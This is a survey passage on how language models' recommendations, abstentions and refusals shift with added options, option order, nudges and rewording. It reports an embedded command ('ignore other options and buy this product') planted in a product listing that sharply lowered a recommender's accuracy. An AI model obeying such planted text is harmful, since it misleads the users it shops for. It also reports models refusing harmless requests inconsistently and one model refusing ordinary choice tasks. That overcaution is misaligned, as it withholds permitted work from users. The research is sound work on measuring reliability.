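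With a penalty of L points, guessing gains points on average when the chance p of being right satisfies 4p > L(1 − p), or p > L/(4 + L). Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 raises the break-even chance from 11% to 33%, but the models' choices hardly changed. The higher rates in the last column are partly excusable, because a model that assumes one option must be right, as in an ordinary exam, could sensibly guess. Telling models to abstain when uncertain, without mentioning that every option might be wrong, left Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate at 32.5%.

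How often a model picks "none of the above" also depends on the wrong options listed with it. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models that assign a probability to each option on a list, using lists where only "none of the above" was correct. The models picked it for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random wrong options, but for only 7% to 37% of lists based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), all eleven models tested gave false answers at a different rate when the instructions allowed "none" than when "none" was listed as an option.

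*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of asking about people's rankings when the information was incomplete: an open question, the same question with "if known" added, and a question that listed "there is not enough information to decide" among the answers. Listing that option helped models most in recognizing unanswerable questions, but on one type of question it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it when an answer did exist. In a different task, where models had to pick a valid way of matching people or objects, they rarely chose "none of the above" even when every option was invalid. So models don't always overuse an opt-out. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can pick "not enough information" on a vague doubt, but has to reject every option to justify "none of the above".

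The consistency conditions detect none of these mistakes, because the choices fit a stable ranking of the options. A model that picks "true" from two options, then "unknown" when it is added as a third, could rank "unknown" first. A model that picks a wrong answer after the right one is removed could rank abstaining last. A tester needs questions with known answers to detect such mistakes.

### Preferences among the answers that remain

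Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found a much smaller effect from an opt-out. They had ten models with publicly available weights choose between pairs of people or sentences, in tests of gender bias that gave no factual basis for the choice. The models saw each pair in both orders, 25 times per order. The researchers scored each model from 0 (no overall preference) to 100 (always the same side), then repeated the tests with "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. They concluded that this option rarely moved the score by more than 5 points.

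This is compatible with the large effects that Ling and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model picks a man 80 times out of 100 and a woman 20 times, for a score of 60. When it can also decline, it does so 90 times, and picks the man 8 times and the woman twice. The score is still 60 because it counts only the replies that name someone, and the odds between the man and the woman stay at 4 to 1, as IIA requires. Ling and colleagues count each abstention as a failure to answer correctly, so a similar shift would appear as a very large effect in their results.

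"Rarely" is also too strong for the results. The score moved by 5 points or more in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test set. Fifteen of these came from two test sets, BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, in which nearly every model chose the neutral option more than 80% of the time. On the other three sets, where models mostly chose it less often, 8 of 30 scores moved that much.

Part of the change in scores comes from the scoring method. When a model gave only neutral replies to a pair, the researchers recorded an even split, which pulls the average towards zero. Qwen3.6 35B, for example, fell from 34.2 to 5.4 on BBQ while choosing the neutral option in 95.3% of its replies. That drop is weak evidence that the model became less biased when it did choose. In other cases the preference grew stronger. When asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, Qwen3.5 27B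 went from 44.8 to 63.2, although it declined 84.0% of the time.

Adding an opt-out can also change the choice between the original answers. *Second Guess* (2026) uses such changes to detect uncertainty in small models. It prompts the model with each question twice, inserting "I don't know" at a random position the second time, and treats any change of answer as an abstention. A model with a stable ranking of the options could switch from A to "I don't know", but a switch from A to B violates contraction consistency unless chance or the new position of the options caused it.

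### Stated and revealed preferences

Allowing neutral answers can also change whether a model appears to act on its stated values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models and 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. To measure stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values should generally take priority. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas and recorded which values each chosen action supported. They then ranked the values both ways and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

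When the models had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between their stated preferences and their choices in dilemmas varied widely, and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing "equal" and "depends" as answers only in the questions about stated preferences raised the correlation for most models, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in the dilemmas too lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

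The explanation is that Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings. These made up between 48.2% and 100% of replies about stated preferences, depending on the model. Excluding them removes weak comparisons that a forced choice would have settled almost arbitrarily, so the remaining ranking reflects firmer priorities. But if a model also gives neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, too few choices remain for a reliable ranking. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and ranking them takes at least 15 comparisons. If a model were neutral on 90% of the pairs, only 12 would be left. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect missing data more than a gap between values and actions.

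Across the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models showed closer agreement between their stated and revealed preferences when only the stated-preference questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). When both tests forced a choice, capability and agreement had no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.2).

Studies that force a model to choose between two tasks show which one it picks, but not whether it would rather decline both. Two models could rank the tasks in the same order, with one willing to do both and the other inclined to do neither. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, for example, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they picked. They found stable preferences, including one for technical jobs over real estate work, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. *Social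 Priors* (2026) uses a similar test but lets models opt out and sets the value of opting out at zero, so tasks with positive values are those the model tends to choose over declining.

### Comparing refusal rates across formats

A refusal rate depends on the test format as well as the model. We can't tell which model is more cautious by comparing Astra's 63.0% abstention rate on Arctic questions with Beam's 2.3% refusal rate on real conversations, because Astra had an opt-out on every list of difficult questions, while Beam had to volunteer its refusals. A rate near zero on a forced-choice test is also poor evidence that a model has no doubts or objections.

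Even within one format, a high abstention rate doesn't show good judgment. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 51.0% of the Arctic questions that had no correct answer and 48.5% of those that had one. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of whether the model can detect when an answer is missing, and that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Rates are more useful for comparing two menus or two versions of a model when everything else stays the same. To find out whether adding naproxen to the menu makes an assistant decline more often, a tester should put "not sure" on both menus or on neither. Counting abstentions and volunteered refusals separately also helps, since a model can still write a refusal when the menu offers an opt-out.

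A model's overall abstention rate can stay stable even when its individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) placed the "unknown" option in each of three positions on questions about social bias. Using a single fixed position would have misstated the average abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining depending on where "unknown" appeared.

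## How added options shift recommendations

Most options added to a menu are ordinary alternatives, such as another painkiller, film or job applicant, rather than opt-outs that let an assistant avoid choosing. If the new option isn't the best one, a chooser with a stable ranking keeps its original choice. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) also requires the odds between the original options to stay the same. Language models often shift these odds when an option is added, and they sometimes change their choice even when the new option isn't the best.

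### Kinds of added option

Suppose an assistant recommends ibuprofen half the time and paracetamol half the time. The user then adds a near-duplicate option, such as the same paracetamol in a different box. A sensible assistant would still recommend ibuprofen half the time and split the other half between the two boxes of paracetamol. Under IIA, the assistant would instead recommend each of the three options a third of the time, which is the red bus/blue bus problem.

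When an added option resembles an existing one, it tends to take its share mostly from that one. For example, naproxen tends to take its share mostly from ibuprofen, which works in much the same way. Psychologists call this the similarity effect.

A dominated decoy is an added option that is worse than one of the original options in every respect. It can make that original option more popular, which is called the attraction effect, as the third camera did for camera B in the experiment that Osborne and Rubinstein report. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), an early study of language models, uses a test from a 1982 experiment by Huber and others. Some participants choose between two brands, others also see a third brand that is worse than only one of them, and the experimenter compares the two groups' choices. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a related compromise effect, in which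 the third option makes one of the original two look like a middle option.

Adding an unrelated option, such as a garden hose, to a list of painkillers should not change the odds that a model recommends one drug over another. If those odds do change, the cause must be chance or the way the model processes the list.

### Five kinds of label added to a commercial service

Rajput and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial service that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option rather than generating text. They preregistered their hypotheses, materials and analysis, and then made 299,463 calls to the service.

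The texts came from three datasets. BANKING77 and CLINC150 contain customer messages sorted into 77 and 150 kinds of request, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. The researchers used 1,000 texts from each of the first two and 500 from the third. For each text, the base menu contained the right label and the wrong label that Jev had rated most likely in a preliminary run. The extended menus added a third label.

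To measure the effect, Rajput and colleagues used the log-odds, L = ln(P(right) / P(wrong)), and calculated the change ΔL when the third label appeared. They did this only for 647 contested texts, where both original labels had a probability of at least 5%. Identical calls to Jev often return slightly different probabilities, which makes ΔL² too large on average. The researchers therefore ran every menu twice and calculated:

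y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

Here n₃ is the difference between the two runs of the three-label menu, and n₂ is the difference between the two runs of the two-label menu. If the noise is independent from call to call, the average of y is the squared change that the added label itself caused. The square root of that average is the typical shift.

| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds, BANKING77 | Typical shift in log-odds, CLINC150 | Top choice changed, BANKING77 |
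|---|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20 | 0.21 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the right answer | 0.31 | 0.26 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.24 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.52 | 0.43 | 14.7% |

*Effects of one added label on Jev, from Rajput and colleagues*

A shift of 0.2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 0.5 by about 1.6. The noise in the same measurements was 0.15 to 0.17, so the unrelated label had an effect only slightly larger than the noise. Jev gave that label at most 0.1% of the probability. The paraphrase had an effect up to three times as large as the noise.

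The last column covers all 1,000 BANKING77 texts. When the researchers repeated an identical call, the top choice changed 1% of the time. On contested texts, adding a label changed the top choice in 14% to 16% of texts for most labels and 31% for the paraphrase. These figures count a text if the choice changed in either of two orders, so they may overstate how often a single user would see a change. Some of the changes caused by the paraphrase may also be harmless switches from the wrong answer to its paraphrase, which scored higher than the original wording on a quarter of texts.

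The added labels changed Jev's answers but hardly affected their accuracy, which was 85.5% on the base menus and between 85.3% and 86.1% on the extended ones.

### What the paraphrase takes its share from

Rajput and colleagues also used the paraphrase to compare two theories of choice. In Luce's model, a duplicate takes probability from every option in proportion to that option's share. Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, assumes that people pick a feature, discard the options that lack it, and repeat with another feature until one option is left. A duplicate has the same features as the original, so the two are kept or discarded together, and the duplicate takes half of the original's share and nothing from the other options.

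| Label | Before the paraphrase | Luce's prediction | Elimination by aspects | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 66% | 49% | 66% | 64% |
| Wrong answer | 34% | 26% | 17% | 24% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | – | 26% | 17% | 12% |

*Average probabilities on 547 contested texts; the predictions follow from the first column, and rounding affects the totals*

With Jev, the right answer lost almost no probability, which is close to what elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined share, where the theory predicts half. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev treats a paraphrase as a partial substitute. This violates IIA, but it is mostly better for a user than obeying IIA, because the right answer doesn't lose a quarter of its probability to a rewording of the wrong one.

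Adding labels similar to the wrong answer also took probability mainly from that answer and moved the odds towards the right answer by about 10%. This is the similarity effect. The attraction effect would have moved the odds the other way, but the test wasn't well suited to finding it because category labels have no price or quality on which one could be clearly worse than another.

Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two other models to see where the shifts come from. Kev-4B scores each option separately, and its odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small language model that receives the whole list in its prompt, shifted by 0.70 to 1.10, far more than Jev. Chat assistants also receive the options together, so this result may be more relevant to them, although this Qwen model hasn't had the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

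### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues also lengthened Jev's menus to as many as 255 labels. When they added unrelated labels, the typical shift grew from 0.26 with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 would turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. The added labels pushed the odds against the right answer, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. When they instead added labels from the same dataset, using unrelated ones once those ran out, the shift at 255 options was 0.80 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

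Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, a publicly available model that does the same job as Jev. They used menus of up to 35 options, with each longer menu containing all the shorter ones. Each doubling of the menu's length multiplied the odds of the right answer against a fixed rival by 1.3 to 7.9. In Jev, unrelated padding had lowered the odds, so a company could not apply a standard correction for menu length.

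Laya's picks were steadier than its probabilities. Khan and colleagues combined its answers on pairs of options to predict its answers on longer lists. The predictions came within 4.7 percentage points of Laya's accuracy but missed its probabilities by 9 to 23 points. The test texts were synthetic, and another language model labelled them.

Removing an option can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is to the respondent. With every answer listed, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. If "not at all important", which had almost no probability, is removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

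### Films and portfolios

A recommendation often has no right answer, whereas classifying a text usually does. In the 2026 workshop paper *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models on film recommendations built from MovieLens-100K, a collection of real users' ratings.

| Condition | Violation rate across the four models |
|---|---|
| Contraction consistency (Sen's property alpha) | 37–65% |
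| IIA | 30–59% |
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Expansion consistency (Sen's property beta) | 4–6% |

For shortlists, WARP adds a condition called expansion consistency. If two films are both on the shortlist and more films are added to the menu, either both must stay on the shortlist or both must drop off.

If choices were random, three choices between pairs would form a cycle a quarter of the time, so the models did much better than chance on transitivity. A random chooser would violate contraction consistency half the time when the smaller menu has two films, and 80% of the time when it has five. On short menus, the film recommenders' picks would therefore be hardly more consistent than random ones. Some violations may also occur because responses to identical requests vary, which could be tested only by repeating menus.

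Buchanan and Foster found the same contrast between pairs and longer menus when models chose between investment portfolios. The models' choices between pairs rarely formed cycles, but adding an inferior third portfolio often changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other.

If their IIA score for a single comparison is s, the odds changed by a factor of 2/s − 1. Llama 3.1 8B's average score of 0.920 corresponds to a factor of about 1.2, GPT-4o's 0.301 to about 5.6, and Gemma 4 31B's 0.122 to about 15. These conversions are rough because the scores are averages. The researchers also had to estimate the odds for GPT-4o and the Claude models from 50 replies per menu, and sampling error alone lowers the score.

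A model can have a low IIA score even if its recommendation rarely changes. For example, if the odds that it picks one portfolio over another fall from 1,000:1 to 67:1, they have changed by a factor of 15, but the model still nearly always picks the first. Gemma 4 responded most strongly to differences between portfolios, and Llama 3.1 8B least. Buchanan and Foster also trained three versions of Llama that differed only in how strongly they responded, and the IIA score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496 as the response got stronger. The score therefore partly measures how decisive a model is, and a more decisive model can score lower while giving steadier recommendations.

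### Smartwatches and random utility

IIA is stricter than random utility, which only requires each choice to follow a ranking drawn from a fixed distribution. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash meet this weaker requirement when choosing from menus of Apple Watches. The 8,807 menus, drawn from 18 watches, included every pair, every set of three, and 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model chose from each menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order, for about 17.6 million choices per model.

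Under random utility, a model's choices from smaller menus limit its choices from larger ones. Suppose a model picks watch x over y 90% of the time and over z 80% of the time. Regularity means that it can pick x from all three at most 80% of the time. It must also pick x from all three at least 70% of the time. If every choice follows a ranking, y beats x in 10% of the rankings and z beats x in 20%, so at most 30% of the rankings can put either of them above x.

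With 18 watches there are about 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings, so a direct check is impractical. Chang and colleagues developed a faster method that finds the choice probabilities closest to the observed ones that satisfy all the limits. The distance between the two measures how far the model is from random utility.

| Model | p-value | Distance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.000 | 13.390 | 11.942–14.836 |
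| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.000 | 7.221 | 5.453–8.988 |

The p-values mean that choices generated by a random utility model would almost never deviate this much from random utility by chance. No fixed mixture of rankings explains either model's choices. DeepSeek's choices were closer to random utility than GPT-6 Luna's, and the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level.

The p-values don't show that the departures are large. With 2,000 replies per menu, the standard error of a 50% share is only 1.1 percentage points, and thousands of menus together can reveal much smaller discrepancies. Unlike the CCEI, the distance has no natural upper limit, and it doesn't show how often a shopper would get a different recommendation. The models may have violated regularity or only one of the more complicated limits.

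### Decoys in hiring

An earlier study, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), tested the attraction effect on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models chose between two job candidates, with or without a third who was worse than only one of them. Adding the third candidate usually increased how often the models chose the one who was better than the third, as in experiments with people. Phantom decoys, which are attractive options that the chooser can't have, had a less consistent effect.

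The attraction effect depended on how the decoy's qualifications compared with those of the other candidates. In the first experiment, GPT-4 showed no attraction effect for a mechanical engineering job. Valkanova and Yordanov then tried decoys with many combinations of qualifications. Only a narrow range of decoys affected GPT-3.5's choices, while a wider range affected GPT-4's. A test with one decoy could easily miss the effect. Both models are several generations old, so these results are mainly useful for designing new tests.

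### Defaults, suggestions and product labels

A website can also influence a choice by changing how it presents the options. Such a change is called a nudge if it leaves the chooser free to pick any option. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) distinguishes defaults, which people can accept without thinking, from information about what others chose, which they have to consider.

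Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game that psychologists had used to study nudges in people. The player chooses among several baskets of prizes. The player knows how many points each type of prize is worth, but has to pay to see how many of each a basket contains. In one version, the game offers a default basket, the one with the most prizes regardless of their value. In another, it suggests an extra basket and reveals part of its contents. In a third, it makes information about one type of prize cheaper.

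Accepting the default is a good strategy in this game, and it raised average earnings.

| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

*Estimated average earnings; random play earns 150 points and perfect play 183.6*

With a default, the four models in the table had exactly the same average, as they would if they always accepted it. This worked well here because the default was usually a good basket, but a company could just as easily make its most profitable product the default.

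*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), a later version of the study, found that weak cues with slight effects on people had larger effects on models, both good and bad. Some recent reasoning models responded about as much as people did, but only in some configurations, and they used a lot of compute to do so.

Similar cues appear on real shopping sites. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) introduced ABxLab, a test that varies prices, ratings and labels such as "best seller" and "expert recommended". According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), these changes shifted agents' choices by large and predictable amounts.

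*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how several product labels affected a shopping agent's choices. In August 2025, an "overall pick" label multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 6.7, with price and rating held constant. The labelled product could cost about 2.4 times as much as an unlabelled one and be equally likely to be chosen. A "sponsored" label lowered the odds by about 23%. When the researchers told the agent to ignore position and prioritize price, the "overall pick" label offset a price increase of only about 4%.

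A shopping agent can also favour a product through the questions it asks the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this on 40 synthetic shopping cases. The products on offer stayed the same, but the model received different information about the user depending on the question. A language model picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a question targeted to favour that product. The targeted question made the choice worse in 12 cases and better in none.

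### False claims about an option

Sellers and applicants can add misleading information to their own descriptions. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of research papers, products or job applicants, usually with five options. One option was slightly better than the rest. For products and applicants, each of the others missed one requirement. The researchers then added a false claim to one of the weaker options and measured how often the models still picked the best one.

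| Model | Papers: prestigious affiliation | Products: high sales | Applicants: endorsement by an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% → 60.0% | 86.5% → 62.5% | 64.5% → 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% → 57.0% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 83.5% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 84.0% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 82.0% → 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% → 68.0% | 89.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 74.5% |

*How often each model picked the best option, before and after the false claim*

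The largest drops are hard to dismiss, but changes of about 10 points could reflect differences between test runs. Before the researchers added any claim, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on job applicants varied between 56.5% and 91.0% across their experiments. Its accuracy even rose from 67.5% to 94.5% when they added a command to hire the weaker applicant.

Not all of these responses are clearly biases. High sales and a respected endorsement would be some evidence of quality if true, and the models could not check them. An embedded command such as "ignore other options and buy this product" is a clearer case of bias, because it contains no information about quality. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on products from 86.5% to 40.5%.

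### Close choices and newer models

The effects are largest when the original choice is close. Tang and colleagues showed this by varying how many more requirements the best job applicant met than the others. With a gap of one requirement, a false endorsement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%, and the embedded command lowered it by 23.5 points. With a gap of two, accuracy was 98.5% without the endorsement and 99.0% with it, and the embedded command had no effect.

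Jev's results fit this pattern, since its top choice changed almost three times as often on contested texts as on all the BANKING77 texts. Buchanan and Foster likewise conclude that their models' rankings stay fairly stable and that shifts are visible only when a model is nearly indifferent. If a user asks an assistant to choose between a good laptop and a terrible one, adding a third laptop to the list is unlikely to change the recommendation. But people are more likely to ask for help when the options are close.

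Newer models are not reliably more stable. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the embedded command on products that had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, but false affiliations and endorsements lowered its accuracy more. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Gemma 4 31B had a lower IIA score than Gemma 2 9B (0.122 versus 0.327), although the newer model is also larger and more decisive. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash failed the random utility test, but Chang and colleagues didn't test older models. No study here gave a long series of models the same menus, so it is unclear whether the problem is shrinking.

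### The lack of refusal data

Most of these tests measure recommendations, and few vary the options while recording refusals. Jev and Laya only return probabilities for the listed options, so they can't decline. The shopping and hiring studies focus on which option the model picks. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a software guide, reports nine preference reversals after a third option was added in a content-moderation scenario, but the model was the older GPT-4o mini. None of these results shows whether adding an option makes an assistant refuse more often.

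The smartwatch experiment could be adapted to answer that question. With 2,000 replies per menu, a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 13% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. But models rarely have reason to refuse questions about watches, so the menus would need to cover subjects such as medicines or security tools, where an added option might change the response.

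## Refusals that change with order, wording and earlier turns

An assistant's response can change even when the options stay the same. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026), a study of how language models handle risk, found an extreme case. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose 89% of the time when a gamble was described before a safe option, but only 1% of the time when the safe option came first.

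### The autonomy task

The task describes the model as an AI system operating under one of two sets of rules. TightRein lets it make a fixed number of decisions without human review, such as 45 in every 100. FreeRein has a 50% chance of allowing 80 and a 50% chance of allowing only 10, so it also averages 45. The researchers varied the fixed number to find the point at which a model switches between the options. The older Opus 5 answered without objecting. It once chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, explaining that human review catches errors it might miss.

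With equal numbers of calls in each order, Opus 5.5's overall refusal rate on this task would be 45%. A tester who used only one order would have concluded that the model almost always refuses the task or almost never does, depending on the order. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since even with only 50 calls per order, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points.

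The autonomy task was one of 21 in the main set. In eight of them, the model was asked to choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble, on behalf of itself, another AI or a person. Opus 5.5 refused every time when choosing for itself, even in a version where the tokens had no consequences. It refused 69% of the time when choosing for a person, less often when the person's tokens were worth money, and least often when choosing for another AI. The other 13 tasks were short scenarios. Opus 5.5 refused 70% of calls in the scenarios about AI systems and 33% in those about human matters such as medicine and farming.

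The subject of the decision clearly affects refusals but doesn't fully explain them. Opus 5.5 also refused up to 33% of calls that offered a gamble with no story attached, and neither the size nor the spread of the payoffs explained these refusals. On the same prompts, Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls and Sonnet 5 none of 18,150.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 was reacting to the wording rather than the decision. They couldn't investigate further because the safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason. The cause may be an Anthropic filter that blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning, since many replies in the study include written reasoning. But Anthropic applies the same kind of block to Opus 5, which refused nothing, and it is unclear why such a filter would react to the order of the options.

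The two versions can have very different refusal rates even if a filter scores them almost the same. If the filter blocks every request that scores above some cutoff, a small change in score can move a borderline request from nearly always allowed to nearly always blocked.

The refusals also undermine the usual remedy for order effects, which is to ask in both orders and average the answers. If a tester makes 100 calls in each order and drops the refusals, 11 answers remain from the gamble-first order and 99 from the other. Nine tenths of the remaining answers then come from one order, so averaging them doesn't cancel out a preference for whichever option comes first. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis.

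### Stable choices between gambles

Other leading models were much less sensitive to order when they chose between gambles. In a separate experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues asked four models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens, 50 times for each amount. They used the answers to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount at which it is equally likely to choose either option. A chooser who cares only about the average payoff has a certainty equivalent of 10.

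The researchers then changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the certain amounts appeared together or one at a time. They also tried 37 wordings and about 30 added sentences, including "It is a Tuesday."

| Model | Repeated runs | Order | Together or one at a time | Answer format | Rewording | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
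| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

*Variation in the certainty equivalent, in tokens. The first column is a standard deviation and the others are the largest difference between versions, leaving out the most variable fifth of rewordings and added sentences. Lower numbers mean more stable choices.*

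One sentence in the paper describes Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other models, but by the paper's definitions, Opus 5's higher numbers mean it is less stable. Changing the order moved its certainty equivalent by almost one token, about a tenth of the gamble's average payoff. A shift that size changes the choice only when the two options are close in value.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models become stable when they calculate each option's average payoff and pick the option with the higher one, because the calculation gives the same result however the question is put. Their tests of 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, fit this explanation. Newer models were generally more stable and closer to choosing by average payoff. Early models also came closer to choosing this way when the researchers told them to reason before answering.

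If this is right, stability on gambles is weak evidence of stability on questions that no calculation can settle. The researchers found some support for this. When a bad outcome in a scenario had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording moved models' certainty equivalents by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In three scenarios where it was unclear whether the model should maximize a number or show restraint, rewording moved them by 0.15 to 0.24. Many borderline requests are similar, because no clear rule determines whether the assistant should help.

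### Paraphrases of harmless requests

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested whether models refuse one wording of a harmless request and accept another. They took 2,000 prompts from three collections of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, and generated five paraphrases of each. Some paraphrases changed the formality, and others softened or hardened a keyword. After automatic checks for similar meaning, different wording and harmlessness, they had about 10,000 prompts. They gave these to nine models at temperature zero and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

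For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning. They then scored each pair on how differently the model processed the two texts:

Score = 0.4 × difference in word representations + 0.1 × difference in word probabilities + 0.5 × difference in overall predictability

The Confusion Index of a refused prompt is its average score over those five pairs, and a model's index is the average over all the prompts it refused. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index across refused prompts.

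| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
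| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused the same share of prompts but had very different Confusion Rates. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a refusal rate doesn't show how consistent the refusals are. With six wordings per request, a model that refuses 5% of prompts could in principle be refusing every wording of 5% of the requests or a single wording of 30% of them.

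The Confusion Rate probably exaggerates the difference between the two models, though. Their average indexes are 0.737 and 0.670, and the index varies little within each model, so the cutoff of 0.75 is just above one average and far above the other. A slightly lower cutoff would change the rates considerably. The index also rises as the model processes the refused and accepted prompts more differently, but the clearest contradiction would be refusing one of two nearly identical prompts and accepting the other. A more direct measure would be the share of requests that a model refuses in some wordings and accepts in others.

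Anonto and colleagues also compared types of paraphrase, using Mistral 7B. The Confusion Rate for refusals was 27.8% on risky-looking paraphrases, 59.4% on safe paraphrases that shared many words with the original, and 27.3% on safe paraphrases that shared few. They conclude that refusals near risky wording are more coherent, but overlap in wording explains the 59.4% rate better than risk does, because safe paraphrases with little overlap had almost the same rate as risky-looking ones.

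Wording may matter partly because of how companies train models to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) links over-refusal to stock refusal sentences in the training examples, mainly in tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained on these sentences depended more on isolated risky words than models trained only on the reasons for refusing, which responded to more informative parts of the request. Dependence on keywords could make models refuse harmful requests more reliably but harmless ones more erratically. Larsen found a weak correlation between words such as "bomb" or "kill" in harmful prompts and more stable responses, which fits the first of these effects.

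In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found that refusals can depend on the form of a message even when its overall meaning is the same.

Other rewordings change what the user is asking for. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models on 116 rewritten requests about research misconduct, each with one feature changed. Refusals changed especially when the new version asked whether an action was acceptable rather than for help with it. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts. These results don't show inconsistency, because explaining a topic is different from providing instructions.

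### Personas and roles

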